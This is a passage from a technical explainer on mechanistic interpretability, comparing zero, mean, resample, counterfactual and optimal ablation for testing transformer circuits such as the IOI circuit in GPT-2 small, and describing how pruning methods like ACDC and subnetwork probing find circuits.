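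Cosine similarity is a poor measure of that information. Suppose an edge carries the vector (100, 1) when the first name is the answer and (100, −1) when the second is. Their similarity is 0.9998, yet exchanging them reverses the answer. Yu and colleagues found a similarity of 0.597 even when the replacement came from a completely different sentence, which suggests that much of each activation is the same on any input. Only activations from a matched prompt can leak information about the prompt being tested, since averages and randomly drawn activations don't depend on it.

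The better argument for zeros is that averages and resampled activations supply everything the prompts in the set have in common. In the earlier (a − 5)² example, resampling would let a circuit leave out A even though the network depends on it, whereas zero ablation forces the circuit to include it. Similarly, DiscoGP kept every MLP layer in its IOI circuit, along with more heads in the lower layers than ACDC did. Wang and colleagues had found that the model can't do IOI without the MLPs, but they left them running and so never had to explain what the MLPs contribute.

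However, a standalone circuit must also include components that do nothing specific to the task, such as one whose constant output the next layer subtracts. That is acceptable if the goal is to find the smallest part of GPT-2 small that can do IOI alone, but a circuit meant to explain how the model picks the name doesn't need parts that only keep the activations in their usual range.

Researchers still use this approach. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) sets pruned edges to zero so that information flows only through the selected ones, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies DiscoGP to speech.

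### ACDC with zeros and with corrupted activations

Conmy and colleagues tested directly whether replacing activations with zeros helps a search algorithm find the right circuit. They took five tasks that already had accepted circuits and checked how well the algorithm, ACDC, recovered each circuit's edges. Two of the tasks, IOI and Greater-Than, use GPT-2 small. In Greater-Than, the model must continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. In the docstring task, a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The last two tasks use tiny transformers that a program called tracr compiled from written algorithms. One computes the proportion of a list so far that is the letter x, and the other reverses a list.

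The score is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct edges the algorithm finds against the share of incorrect edges it includes as its threshold varies. A perfect search scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.

| Task | Corrupted activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Tracr, proportion | 0.679 | 1.000 |
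| Tracr, reverse | 0.200 | 1.000 |

In the first three rows ACDC minimised KL divergence. In the last two it minimised squared error, because those networks don't output probabilities.

Corrupted activations did better than zeros on all three language tasks. In one docstring run, switching to zeros at the same threshold gave a circuit with 177 edges instead of 98, and its KL divergence from the model was 3.35 instead of 0.67. Zeros lowered the scores of Subnetwork Probing, an algorithm that learns a mask by gradient descent, even more than those of ACDC. Subnetwork Probing's score fell from 0.823 to 0.486 on IOI and from 0.806 to 0.163 on Greater-Than.

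Zero ablation recovered the circuit perfectly on the two tracr tasks. Of the five tasks, only these have a true circuit that is certain, because someone wrote the algorithm. For the language tasks, the researchers who found the accepted circuits had used activations from other prompts, which favors a search that does the same. Conmy and colleagues also warn that these circuits probably contain superfluous edges and miss important ones. But compiled networks are a poor guide to trained ones, because they probably have much less of the constant background output that makes zero ablation so disruptive in a model like GPT-2.

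Corrupted activations work poorly on the tracr tasks partly because any two lists have the same positions. A component that depends only on position outputs the same thing for both, so replacing its activation changes nothing and the component looks irrelevant. ACDC recovered none of these components until Conmy and colleagues randomised the position information in the corrupted inputs.

Zeros also did better than corrupted activations on induction, the continuation of repeated patterns, in a two-layer model. This task had no accepted circuit to recover, so Conmy and colleagues measured how well the pruned network performed for its size. All three algorithms they tried generally reached a lower loss with zeros. This surprised them, because zeros should do more damage. They suggest that the model contains "negative" components that work against the right answer, and that zeros disrupt these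 more.

That can't be the whole explanation, because zeros also gave a lower loss in networks with shuffled weights, where no component has learned to oppose the right answer. Subnetwork Probing with zeros, and a third algorithm that ranks components by importance, even found subgraphs that did fairly well in the shuffled networks. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods are more prone to finding circuits that don't exist. A low loss under zeros is therefore weak evidence that the search has found the model's own circuit.

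### Means in weight-sparse transformers

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI make a more modest case for using mean activations in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They trained small transformers on Python code while holding nearly all the weights at zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then pruned the model to the smallest set of nodes that reached a target loss and froze every other node at its mean activation.

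They took the mean over the pretraining data, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same templates as the task. Replacing activations with the wider average removes more information, including most of what the prompts for a single task have in common. The circuit then has to supply that shared information itself, as it would under zero ablation, but the rest of the network stays closer to its usual range than it would with zeros.

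Gao and colleagues admit that their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing, which requires activations with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable. They tested a version of this by forcing each node to take one of two values. This worked for some tasks but not for others, and some nodes clearly need more than two values. For example, one node in a circuit that counts brackets has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

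Causal scrubbing also requires that irrelevant nodes can take any value they have on the pretraining data. In early experiments, this was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation. Gao and colleagues call mean ablation a strictly weaker version of the requirement. This is true if later layers use the activation linearly and the loss is convex, like squared error, because the loss at the average activation then can't exceed the average loss over all the activations. It isn't true in general, since the (a − 5)² network passes under resampling and fails under mean ablation.

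They nevertheless think that little is lost by using the mean, and they answer Redwood's three objections in turn. The first objection is that mean values take the model off-distribution. They reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the frozen nodes. This reply is stronger for a weight-sparse model than for an ordinary one. One of their circuits closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them, so at most 32 edges can bring unfamiliar values into those components. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, every head in the last layer receives the output of all 132 heads in earlier layers.

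They add that even when the circuit depends on frozen nodes, unfamiliar activations should harm performance much more often than they help. They give a similar answer to the second objection, that mean activations affect performance unpredictably. This may add noise and make circuits look worse on average, but it is unlikely to make them look better. If freezing a node harms performance, the pruning algorithm must keep more nodes to reach the target loss, so the circuit comes out larger than it should. That counts against the researchers' claim that the circuit is simple.

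This is plausible for an ablation chosen at random. Training has tuned the network to do well on ordinary activations, so most departures from them should make it worse. But a pruning algorithm tries a huge number of combinations of ablations and keeps those with a low loss, so it may well find a helpful one even if only one in a thousand helps.

Such help does occur in other models. In the induction results of Conmy and colleagues, the more destructive replacement gave the lower loss. Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 1.486 for pruned IOI circuits under mean ablation, where 1 would match the model. Neither result comes from a weight-sparse transformer, which has fewer routes for such effects. Still, "more often harms than helps" isn't enough to rule out a misleadingly good result once an optimiser has selected the circuit.

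The third objection was that a constant removes variation the model depends on. Gao and colleagues reply with the reverse test, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model intact. Performance collapses, so the circuit contains something the model needs. They say the test reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

Redwood's own example shows why some risk remains. In it, the model relies on modules M1 and M2, and M3 takes over from M2 when M2 outputs its average. A pruning algorithm could keep M1 and M3 and freeze M2 at its average, and the circuit would perform well. In the reverse test, researchers would ablate M1 and M3 and leave M2 running. If the model needs M1, it would fail, so the circuit would pass this test too, even though the intact model uses M2 and not M3.

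### What matched prompts have in common

Gao and colleagues also argue against counterfactual patching. One of their tasks is to predict whether a Python variable name should be followed by ".add" or "+=", which depends on whether the variable holds a set or a string. The prompts come in pairs that differ only in how the code first defines the variable. For example, one prompt sets "current" to an empty set and the other sets it to an empty string.

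The model solves this in two steps. An attention head first copies the name "current" to the position where the code defines the variable. When the name appears again at the end of the prompt, another head uses it to find that position and retrieve the type. The model needs the name because a program may contain several definitions.

If a researcher replaces the activation that carries the name with its value on the matched prompt, the output stays the same, because the variable is called "current" there too. The head that copies the name then appears to be irrelevant. Freezing the head's output at its mean removes the name, so the model can no longer find the definition and the pruning algorithm has to keep the head. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that circuits reached good scores much more easily with patching, but that these circuits were "qualitatively unsatisfying".

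ACDC had the same problem when it missed positional components in the tracr networks. The problem is an objection to matched prompts, not to resampling in general. A randomly drawn program would usually contain a different variable name, so resampling from the pretraining data would also have revealed the copying head. Researchers who know beforehand that the name might matter can also vary it within each pair.

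### The optimal constant

Li and Janson accept that zeros and means can mislead, but they think the remedy is a better constant. They start from a question: how well could the model have done on the task without this component? To answer it, they leave the rest of the model unchanged, replace the component's output with something that carries no information about the prompt, and compare the result with the model's original output. Many replacements meet these conditions. Li and Janson choose the one that does the least damage:

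a* = the value of a that minimises E[ L( M(X; A ← a), M(X) ) ]

Here L is a loss, such as KL divergence, that measures how far the ablated model's output is from the original model's, and E is the average over the task's prompts X.

They take the minimum because, when two replacements both remove all of the component's information about the prompt, the missing information can't explain why one does more damage than the other. The extra damage must come from spoofing, in which the new value gives later components misleading information.

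They also prove that a replacement drawn at random, without regard to the prompt, can't give a lower expected loss than the best constant. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is fixed at a. The expected loss under a random replacement is the average of g over the values it might take, and that average can't be lower than the smallest value of g, which is g(a*). Optimal ablation therefore never increases the loss more than zero, mean or resample ablation does. In this sense it is the canonical choice, though only for a particular task and loss.

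Li and Janson illustrate spoofing with a classifier that has two inputs, x and x′, and relies entirely on component A to tell them apart. It assigns probability 1 to the correct label for each input. If A provided no information, a sensible output would be a probability of 0.5 for each label, which gives a KL divergence of log 2, about 0.69. If a researcher instead inserts A's activation from x′ while the model processes x, the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong label and the divergence is infinite.

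The inserted activation in this example is normal for the component, so it isn't enough for a replacement to be on-distribution. Li and Janson also doubt that this standard makes much sense inside a network. A neuron's value can usually be predicted almost exactly from the values of others in its layer, so replacing nearly any single activation creates a combination the network has never produced. Li and Janson care about how later components respond, so to them an unfamiliar value is harmless if it produces the same response as the original.

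In the example of a component A that outputs 4 or 6, if y = a, fixing A at a constant c gives an average squared error of (c − 5)² + 1, so the optimal constant is 5. If y = (a − 5)², 4 and 6 are both optimal constants. The table lists the resulting errors alongside the earlier ones.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = a | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| y = (a − 5)² | 576 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

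Optimal ablation matches the best of the other methods in both rows. In the first row, the optimal constant equals the mean because the network uses *a* linearly. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant whenever the use is linear and the loss is squared error, and they see their method as an extension of mean ablation to nonlinear networks.

Real networks have no formula for the constant, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. When they ablate a single component, they use a separate constant for each token position. To test a circuit, they fit the constants for all the ablated parts together. The method is impractical with ACDC, which would have to fit new constants for every candidate circuit. Pruning algorithms that already use gradient descent can learn the constants at the same time as the mask.

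### Results on IOI, Greater-Than and factual recall

Li and Janson first ablated each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers separately on IOI. They measured the damage as the KL divergence from the original output.

| | Zero | Mean | Resample | Counterfactual | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average damage | 0.0584 | 0.0405 | 0.0559 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |
| Damage under optimal ablation as a share of this, for the median component | 11.1% | 33.0% | 17.7% | 88.9% | 100% |
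| Rank correlation with counterfactual patching | 0.590 | 0.825 | 0.828 | 1 | 0.907 |

If their argument is right, spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation for the median component. It accounts for more than four fifths of the damage from resampling, even though resampling was supposed to avoid artefacts.

The last row shows how similarly two methods rank the components. Li and Janson think counterfactual patching avoids contradictory signals better than the other earlier methods do, because its two prompts are so similar. They therefore treat the high correlation with it as evidence for their own method. This evidence is limited, because patching with matched prompts has the blind spot that Gao and colleagues describe.

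Li and Janson then searched for whole circuits, using their own pruning algorithm with each kind of ablation. For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, optimal ablation did 32% less damage than counterfactual patching, 62% less than mean ablation and 88% less than resampling. It also did by far the least damage on Greater-Than. They conclude that small circuits can explain much more of the model's behaviour on these tasks than earlier work suggested.

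They also compared pruned circuits with circuits that researchers had found by hand. The table shows how much less damage the best pruned circuits did than the manual ones.

| | IOI | Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal ablation, same number of edges | 29% | 42% |
| Other methods, fewer edges | 84–85% | 70–84% |

Under the other ablation methods, the manual circuits perform far worse than smaller ones that pruning can find. They come much closer to the best possible performance for their size under optimal ablation. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important components, because researchers chose them after studying the mechanism in detail. If so, the other methods exaggerated the damage from ablating the rest of the model.

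This argument assumes that the manual circuits are good, which is part of what a circuit test should establish. The gap may instead be smaller because fitted constants compensate for whatever a circuit lacks. If they help a flawed circuit more than a good one, the two will get similar scores.

Li and Janson also applied their method to factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model. In causal tracing, an existing technique, researchers add random noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", then restore the original activations in a few layers and measure how much of the lost probability for "Paris" returns. The noise removes only part of the information about the subject. Across the test prompts, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% in the intact model, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% when an optimised constant replaced the subject.

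With the constant, the results pointed to fewer layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, whereas no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7%, compared with 7.0% with noise. A narrower result is more useful if it is right, but nobody has independently established which layers of GPT-2 XL retrieve these facts.

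### When the constant does part of the work

The main worry about optimal ablation is that the constants are chosen to make the circuit perform well. Although they can't carry information about a particular prompt, they can carry information about the task and change how the remaining components behave. One constant for every head and MLP layer in GPT-2 small would also require fitting more than 18,000 numbers, because each head's output has 64 independent dimensions and each MLP's has 768.

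Optimal ablation can give a perfect score to a circuit that the model doesn't use. Suppose modules P and Q both compute the right answer, and the output is P + G × Q, where G is a component that is 0 on every ordinary input. The network then always uses P and never Q. Someone proposes that Q alone is the circuit, and ablates P and G. With zeros, averages or resampled values, G stays at 0, nothing from Q reaches the output, and the circuit fails. But an optimiser can set P to 0 and G to 1, which makes the output exactly right on every prompt.

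Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation "may elicit mechanisms that were not previously used" for the task, especially if the network has several ways to reach the same conclusion. But they argue that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a sufficiently complex task, because the redundancy would waste capacity.

The IOI task gives some reason to doubt this reply. GPT-2 small has Backup Name Movers, so it does have a second way to reach the answer on the task Li and Janson studied. Elsewhere in their paper, they point out that training with dropout encourages this kind of redundancy. Their reply is more convincing for a computation with many steps than for copying a name.

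The risk also depends on what a researcher wants to show. If optimal ablation of a component does a lot of damage, the model can't do the task with that component fixed at any value, which is strong evidence that the component matters. Little damage is weaker evidence that it doesn't matter, because the constant may have activated a substitute. For a whole circuit, a good score shows only that the circuit performs well with some set of constants. Comparing the fitted constants with the components' usual values provides a partial check. In the example with P and Q, this would reveal that G had been moved to a value it never normally has.

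## The view that the ablation sets the question

The Redwood team, Yu and colleagues, and Li and Janson each argue for one kind of replacement. Miller and colleagues think no kind is correct in general. Different ablations remove different information, so they give the circuit different tasks, and researchers should decide which task they mean before choosing a method.

In the IOI task, for example, GPT-2 small has to predict that a name comes next and then choose the right one to continue "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If researchers set everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit must do both. If they instead use average activations over IOI-like prompts, those averages already carry the signal that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to choose which one. Miller and colleagues recommend zeros for studying how the model does both steps, and averages for studying only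 how it chooses the name.

The measure of success also has to fit the question. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the logit difference ignores whatever makes the model output a name at all. Zero ablation therefore tests for what makes the model output a name only if the measure takes other words into account, as KL divergence does.

### Six choices in an ablation experiment

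Miller and colleagues list six choices that researchers make when they test a circuit.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | layers, attention heads and MLPs, or neurons |
| What to overwrite | nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output |
| What to put in | zeros, noise, averages, or activations from another prompt |
| Token positions | treat a component as one unit, or separately at each position |
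| Direction | corrupt a clean run, or restore clean activations in a corrupt run |
| Which part to change | the circuit or its complement |

They compared seven earlier works, including those that introduced the IOI circuit and ACDC, and found that no two had made all six choices the same way. They then re-tested three published circuits under several combinations of those choices.

Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by overwriting nodes. For example, their circuit has no edge from the Previous Token heads to the Name Movers, but in their test both groups stayed active, as did the connection between them. When Miller and colleagues also overwrote the missing edges, the score rose to nearly 150%, so on balance those edges had reduced the model's preference for the right name. Miller and colleagues consider this a better test of what Wang and colleagues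 claimed, and they conclude that the circuit is less faithful than the 87% score indicated.

Resampling gave lower scores than averaging, but the difference was statistically significant only when they overwrote nodes. Scores rose as they averaged over more ABC prompts, and averaging over only about four was enough to reproduce the 87%. They suspect that an average over a few prompts still favours particular wrong names, while an average over many only removes the information. This would also explain the lower scores under resampling, which amounts to averaging over a single prompt.

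Even the order of the arithmetic changed the score. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then divided the circuit's average by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both average 2.5, so the score is 100%. If we instead compute a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The second method also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

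The scores also varied widely between prompts, even when the average was good. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and the circuit did consistently better when the repeated name came first in the sentence. A few prompts scored above 10,000%, probably because the model barely prefers the right name on them, which makes the score's denominator close to zero. But the differences between prompts do not depend on dividing by this number. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) used KL divergence, which involves no such ratio, to look for the inputs on which circuit and model differ most. It found that the IOI and docstring circuits fail to match the model even on ordinary prompts from the task.

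The docstring circuit was as sensitive to the method as the IOI circuit. It originally answered 58% of prompts correctly, against 56% for the full model, in a test that resampled whole nodes. The score fell sharply when the test treated each token position separately, as the circuit's description does. Miller and colleagues infer that the model does significant computation at positions the circuit leaves out.

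Not all of these results support the view that the ablation sets the question. Replacing zeros with averages changes what the circuit has to do, but the effect of averaging over only four prompts is an artefact of the small sample, and no question about IOI calls for so few. Miller and colleagues also think some of the choices have a right answer. In their view, researchers who describe a circuit as edges should overwrite edges, and those who specify token positions should test at those positions.

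### Two answers for a program with known code

The tracr networks give the clearest support for their view. Conmy and colleagues searched these compiled networks with corrupted activations and recovered the true circuits poorly, but they had defined the true circuit as the edges the network needs under zero ablation. In the network that computes the proportion of x's, one of these edges supplies an attention head only with token positions. Token positions are the same in every list, so a search that substitutes activations from another list can remove the edge without changing the output.

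Miller and colleagues redefined the true circuit as the edges needed under resampling. They also changed two of the three search algorithms to score edges instead of nodes. All three then recovered the circuits perfectly in both tracr networks.

The new definition makes success easier, since the searches and the answer key now use the same kind of ablation. But success under it does show that the searches hadn't missed anything they could have detected. Everyone agrees that the program reads token positions, but there is disagreement over whether working out the position is part of the task, and the program's code can't settle that. Tests of search algorithms often use published circuits as the answer key, and Miller and colleagues warn that the results can mislead if the circuit's discoverers used a different ablation from the search algorithm.

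### Whether the mean is a cheap substitute for resampling

A commenter on Miller and colleagues' post summarising their results asked whether there was any reason to use mean ablation other than to approximate resampling with less compute. One of the researchers replied that mean ablation doesn't take less compute, since the two methods differ only in the values they insert, and that resampling has the drawback of pushing the model towards one particular wrong answer.

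Their third circuit shows this effect. It comes from Pythia 2.8B, a public language model, and recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Each corrupt prompt named an athlete from a different sport. When averages replaced activations throughout the model, accuracy was about 33%, the same as guessing. When activations from the corrupt prompt replaced them instead, accuracy was 0%, because the model output the other athlete's sport. The circuit by itself also scored 0% under resampling. This score is partly due to the pairing, since an athlete chosen at random would play the right sport about a third of the time. Miller and colleagues add that the result doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance under both methods.

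The commenter then explained that they had a more expensive kind of resampling in mind. Let f(x, v) be the output when the circuit runs on prompt x and everything else has the values v. Mean ablation computes f(x, E[v]), and ordinary resampling computes f(x, v) for a single random v. The commenter regarded both as attempts to approximate

E[f(x, v)],

the average output over all the values v might take.

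In the earlier example of a component that outputs 4 or 6, this average does as well as the best method in each case. If y = a, the two possible outputs average 5, so the squared error is 1, compared with 2 for ordinary resampling. If y = (a − 5)², both outputs are 1, so the error is 0, compared with 1 for mean ablation. The method needs no fitted constant, but a researcher has to run the model many times for each prompt, and averaging the outputs can hide large errors in opposite directions.

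The commenter also argued that a clear enough question has one correct ablation. Someone who asks how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, for example, needs zero ablation. The researcher agreed and said this was what they had meant by "the ablation determines the task". On this view, no ablation method is right for every purpose, but a given purpose may well require a particular one.

### Which prompts the average comes from

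Another commenter objected that "use mean ablation" is incomplete advice unless it specifies which text to average over. An average over general web text should work as well as zeros for finding the components that decide to output a name, because most web text doesn't have a name at that point. The researcher conceded that the wording was imprecise.

In mean ablation, the text used to compute a component's average output can decide whether the component belongs in the circuit. Suppose every prompt in a task is Python code, and one component outputs 1 when the text is Python and 0 otherwise. Its average over the task's prompts is 1, so replacing its output with that average changes nothing, and the circuit can omit the component. If the average instead comes from general text, of which 2% is Python, ablation fixes the component's output at 0.02. Later layers then lose the signal that the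 text is Python, and the circuit has to include the component if they need that signal.

The first average is more convenient for studying how the model chooses between two Python completions, because it keeps components that only recognise the language out of the circuit. But it would leave out an essential part if the study were about everything the model needs to write Python. An average over pretraining text can also be too narrow. Gao and colleagues trained their weight-sparse transformers on Python, so even their pretraining average would preserve a signal that the text is Python.

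Unlike zeros, though, an average over a wide range of text keeps the constant outputs that later layers rely on, while still removing signals specific to Python or to names. Someone who wants the circuit to compute that a name comes next can therefore use this average instead, which weakens the advice to choose zeros for that purpose.

In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) make the same choice explicit in a search algorithm. The algorithm splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and traces how the relevant part affects later components. The irrelevant part is often the average activation over some set of prompts, and the relevant part is the deviation from that average. They note that the correct split is "sometimes specific to the task".

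In counterfactual patching, the matched prompt serves the same purpose as the averaging set. Neel Nanda's *How to Think About Activation Patching* describes a model as an enormous mass of circuits, many of which run on any given input. Some are very common, such as one that recognises English text, and others rarely matter. Changing one aspect of the prompt picks out the circuits that respond to that aspect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in", which the model should continue with "Rome".

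| Replacement activations come from | What the patch can locate |
|---|---|
| the same sentence in Italian | where the model stores the language |
| "The Louvre is in" | where it handles the landmark |

Neither patch would find a component that recognises a factual statement about a place, because all these prompts are such statements. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes for exploring what individual components do and, for confirming a finished circuit, prompts that vary everything it supposedly handles. They are less neutral than Miller and colleagues about the methods, and in most situations prefer activations from other prompts to zeros or averages.

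### Restoring activations and corrupting them

The direction of a patch also changes which components a researcher finds. Inserting corrupt activations into a clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising, shows which patches break the behaviour. Inserting clean activations into a corrupt run, which they call denoising, shows which patches restore it. The two methods can give opposite results.

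Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the answer. C needs both inputs if it acts as an AND gate, but either one is enough if it acts as an OR gate.

| | Corrupt A in a clean run | Restore A in a corrupt run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | the behaviour breaks | nothing changes |
| C = A OR B | nothing changes | the behaviour returns |

Restoring A alone has no effect on the AND gate because B is still corrupt, and corrupting A alone has no effect on the OR gate because B is still clean. The same holds for B. A researcher who patches one component at a time will therefore miss both inputs to an AND gate if they only restore components, and both inputs to an OR gate if they only corrupt them, though they will find C in either case.

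Heimersheim and Nanda also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one of them works only for the neuron, because its clean activation already reflects everything that came before it. Restoring the head isn't enough because "Peace" is still missing. In general, restoring a cross-section of the circuit can be enough to recover the behaviour, but preserving the behaviour when everything else is corrupt requires the whole circuit.

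Name Movers and their backup heads resemble an OR gate, in that either can supply the output, so corrupting the Name Movers makes them look unimportant. Heimersheim and Nanda think ablation usually still reveals the original component because backups compensate only partly, by about 70% in the work they cite. The effect is harder to see in IOI, where the logit difference fell by only 5% when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Movers.

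*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) applies this logic to whole circuits and adds a third gate, the ADDER, whose output is the sum of its inputs. The smallest perfectly faithful circuit needs only one edge into each OR gate, since one is enough to produce the answer. The smallest perfectly complete circuit needs every edge into each OR gate and each ADDER, but only one into each AND gate, since removing a single input stops an AND gate. A search for the smallest circuit can therefore satisfy one criterion but not the other.

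Software for these experiments has begun to match each method to a question. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying the models that score a chatbot's answers, recommends corrupting to find components that must stay intact and restoring to find those that can change the verdict alone. It offers zero ablation as a fallback when no matched pair of prompts exists, rather than as the right method for a separate question.

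### How often the choice changes the conclusion

In one informal experiment, the choice of ablation reversed the direction of a single attention head's measured effect. The experimenter trained a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into a large number of more interpretable features, on one layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. Zeroing a particular head in that layer cut the feature's activation by 57%, which looked like a simple circuit of one head driving one feature. Replacing the head's output with its average, known as mean ablation, instead raised the activation by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's activation by more than about 14%.

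The experimenter blamed the zeros, because a head's output is never exactly zero in training. That may be right, but the average came from the same 2,000 test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If the head signals repetition, the average may have preserved the signal that the feature depends on. Averaging over ordinary text, or resampling from it, would help to tell these explanations apart, but the experimenter tried neither. The result comes from one model and one layer, and the experimenter warned against relying on the exact figures.

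In other studies the choice of ablation method made no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to give sums that were one too high. Ablating a small set of heads made the model give the ordinary sums again, with 100% accuracy. This happened whether the activations were replaced with zeros, with averages over ordinary addition prompts, or separately for each prompt.

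Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks from five models. When the circuits were made of whole heads and MLPs, zeroing a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task about as much as zeroing another task's circuit did. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, so the result is probably not just general damage caused by the zeros.

In both of these studies, researchers ablated the components they thought important and left the rest of the model running. The choice of ablation method may be more likely to change the result when researchers ablate nearly everything else instead. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, uses activations from corrupted prompts for all its circuits. When re-tested with average activations, docstring circuits in two models scored 0.00, while one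 in a third model scored 0.92. Circuits from models without this training were similarly sensitive to the method when a comparable share of edges was ablated, and those that withstood other methods generally kept most of the edges. The result of a small ablation can also depend on the method, as it did for the head in Gemma-2-2B.

### Whether a circuit claim can still fail

If every ablation is legitimate, a circuit claim is hard to refute. Someone whose circuit fails under resampling can reply that resampling tests a different claim, and report the score under mean ablation instead. With six choices and several options for each, some combination may well give a good result.

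The reply is that a claim about a circuit must name its ablation. "These 26 heads perform IOI" is too vague to test. A testable version is "these 26 heads preserve the logit difference when the other heads take their average values over ABC prompts." Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to consider which task they expect the circuit to perform. Zhang and colleagues follow this practice and evaluate a circuit only together with a rule that states what to replace and with what. *Circuit Condensation* compares circuit sizes under a single rule, and says that its edge counts do not imply that a circuit would work if everything else were set to zero.

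Naming the ablation helps most if researchers choose it before they see the scores. Otherwise they can try several and report the best. Naming it also narrows the claim to that ablation. Readers of the IOI work want to know how GPT-2 small picks a name when nobody is overwriting its activations. To learn that from a score under a stated ablation, they also need an argument that the ablation leaves the model's usual method intact. Miller and colleagues explain why two ablations can give different results without either being wrong, but an ablation can also be wrong for its purpose, for example when zeros disturb a layer that relies on a constant input.

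Even when the ablation is stated, the circuit could have been chosen to exploit it. A commenter on *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* warns that anyone free to choose which of many nodes to zero or average can get almost any result by picking important nodes whose removals happen to cancel out.

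## How pruning finds circuits, and the case for trusting them

Pruning algorithms choose which nodes or edges to ablate by looking for a good score, so the commenter's warning is hard to ignore. Researchers who rely on pruning need some reason to think that the result describes the model and is not just a set of deletions that happens to score well. Their best evidence comes from tests that the algorithm did not optimise for.

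### The objective

A mask has one switch m for each node or edge, which is 1 to keep it and 0 to ablate it. Pruning looks for the mask that minimises

L(m) + λ · (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_N).

L(m) is the loss on the task when the network runs with the switched-off parts ablated, and the sum is the number of parts that remain. The constant λ is the penalty for each remaining part. If λ is 0.001, an edge is worth keeping only if deleting it would raise the loss by more than 0.001. Some methods instead fix a target for the loss or the size and look for the best circuit that meets it.

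The loss can compare the circuit's output with the right answers, which rewards the circuit for correcting the model's mistakes, or with the intact model's output, which rewards it for repeating them. The 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small allow 2^32,000 masks, so every algorithm has to find a circuit without testing them all.

### Removing edges one at a time

ACDC starts with the whole graph and works back from the output. At each edge it inserts the activation from a corrupt prompt and measures the KL divergence between the resulting output and the full model's. If the divergence has risen by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the edge permanently, and otherwise it keeps the edge.

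Each decision ACDC makes depends on the ones before it. If two edges carry the same signal and either one is enough, ACDC can delete whichever it visits first without raising the divergence, but then it has to keep the other. Small increases in divergence can also add up. With a threshold of 0.001, a thousand deletions could raise it by almost 1.

ACDC is also slow, because the number of steps grows with the number of edges. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) counts 3.88 million edges in CodeLlama-13B, a language model for code. A faster method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores each edge by using gradients to estimate the effect of removing it, then keeps the edges with the highest scores. It scores all the edges in one step, but the estimates are linear approximations and don't account for which other edges are missing.

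### Learning all the switches together

Gradient descent can adjust every switch at once, so it can account for how deletions interact. But it needs a slope to follow, and an on-or-off switch doesn't have one.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, solved this with switches that are random and partly continuous. They wanted to know whether a pretrained language model already contained a part that could do a given task. Their method, subnetwork probing, sets masked weights, neurons or layers to zero and trains a small classifier on top of what remains. Each switch has a learned number θ, and its value Z at each training step depends on a random number U between 0 and 1:

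S = sigmoid( [ln(U / (1 − U)) + θ] / β )

Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2 · S − 0.1))

The constant β controls how gradual the switch is. Z is exactly 0 when S is below 1/12 and exactly 1 when S is above 11/12. Between those values, Z rises with S. The probability that Z is not 0 is sigmoid(θ + β · ln 11), and the training objective uses the sum of these probabilities as a smooth estimate of the circuit's size. After training, a cutoff turns each switch fully on or off.

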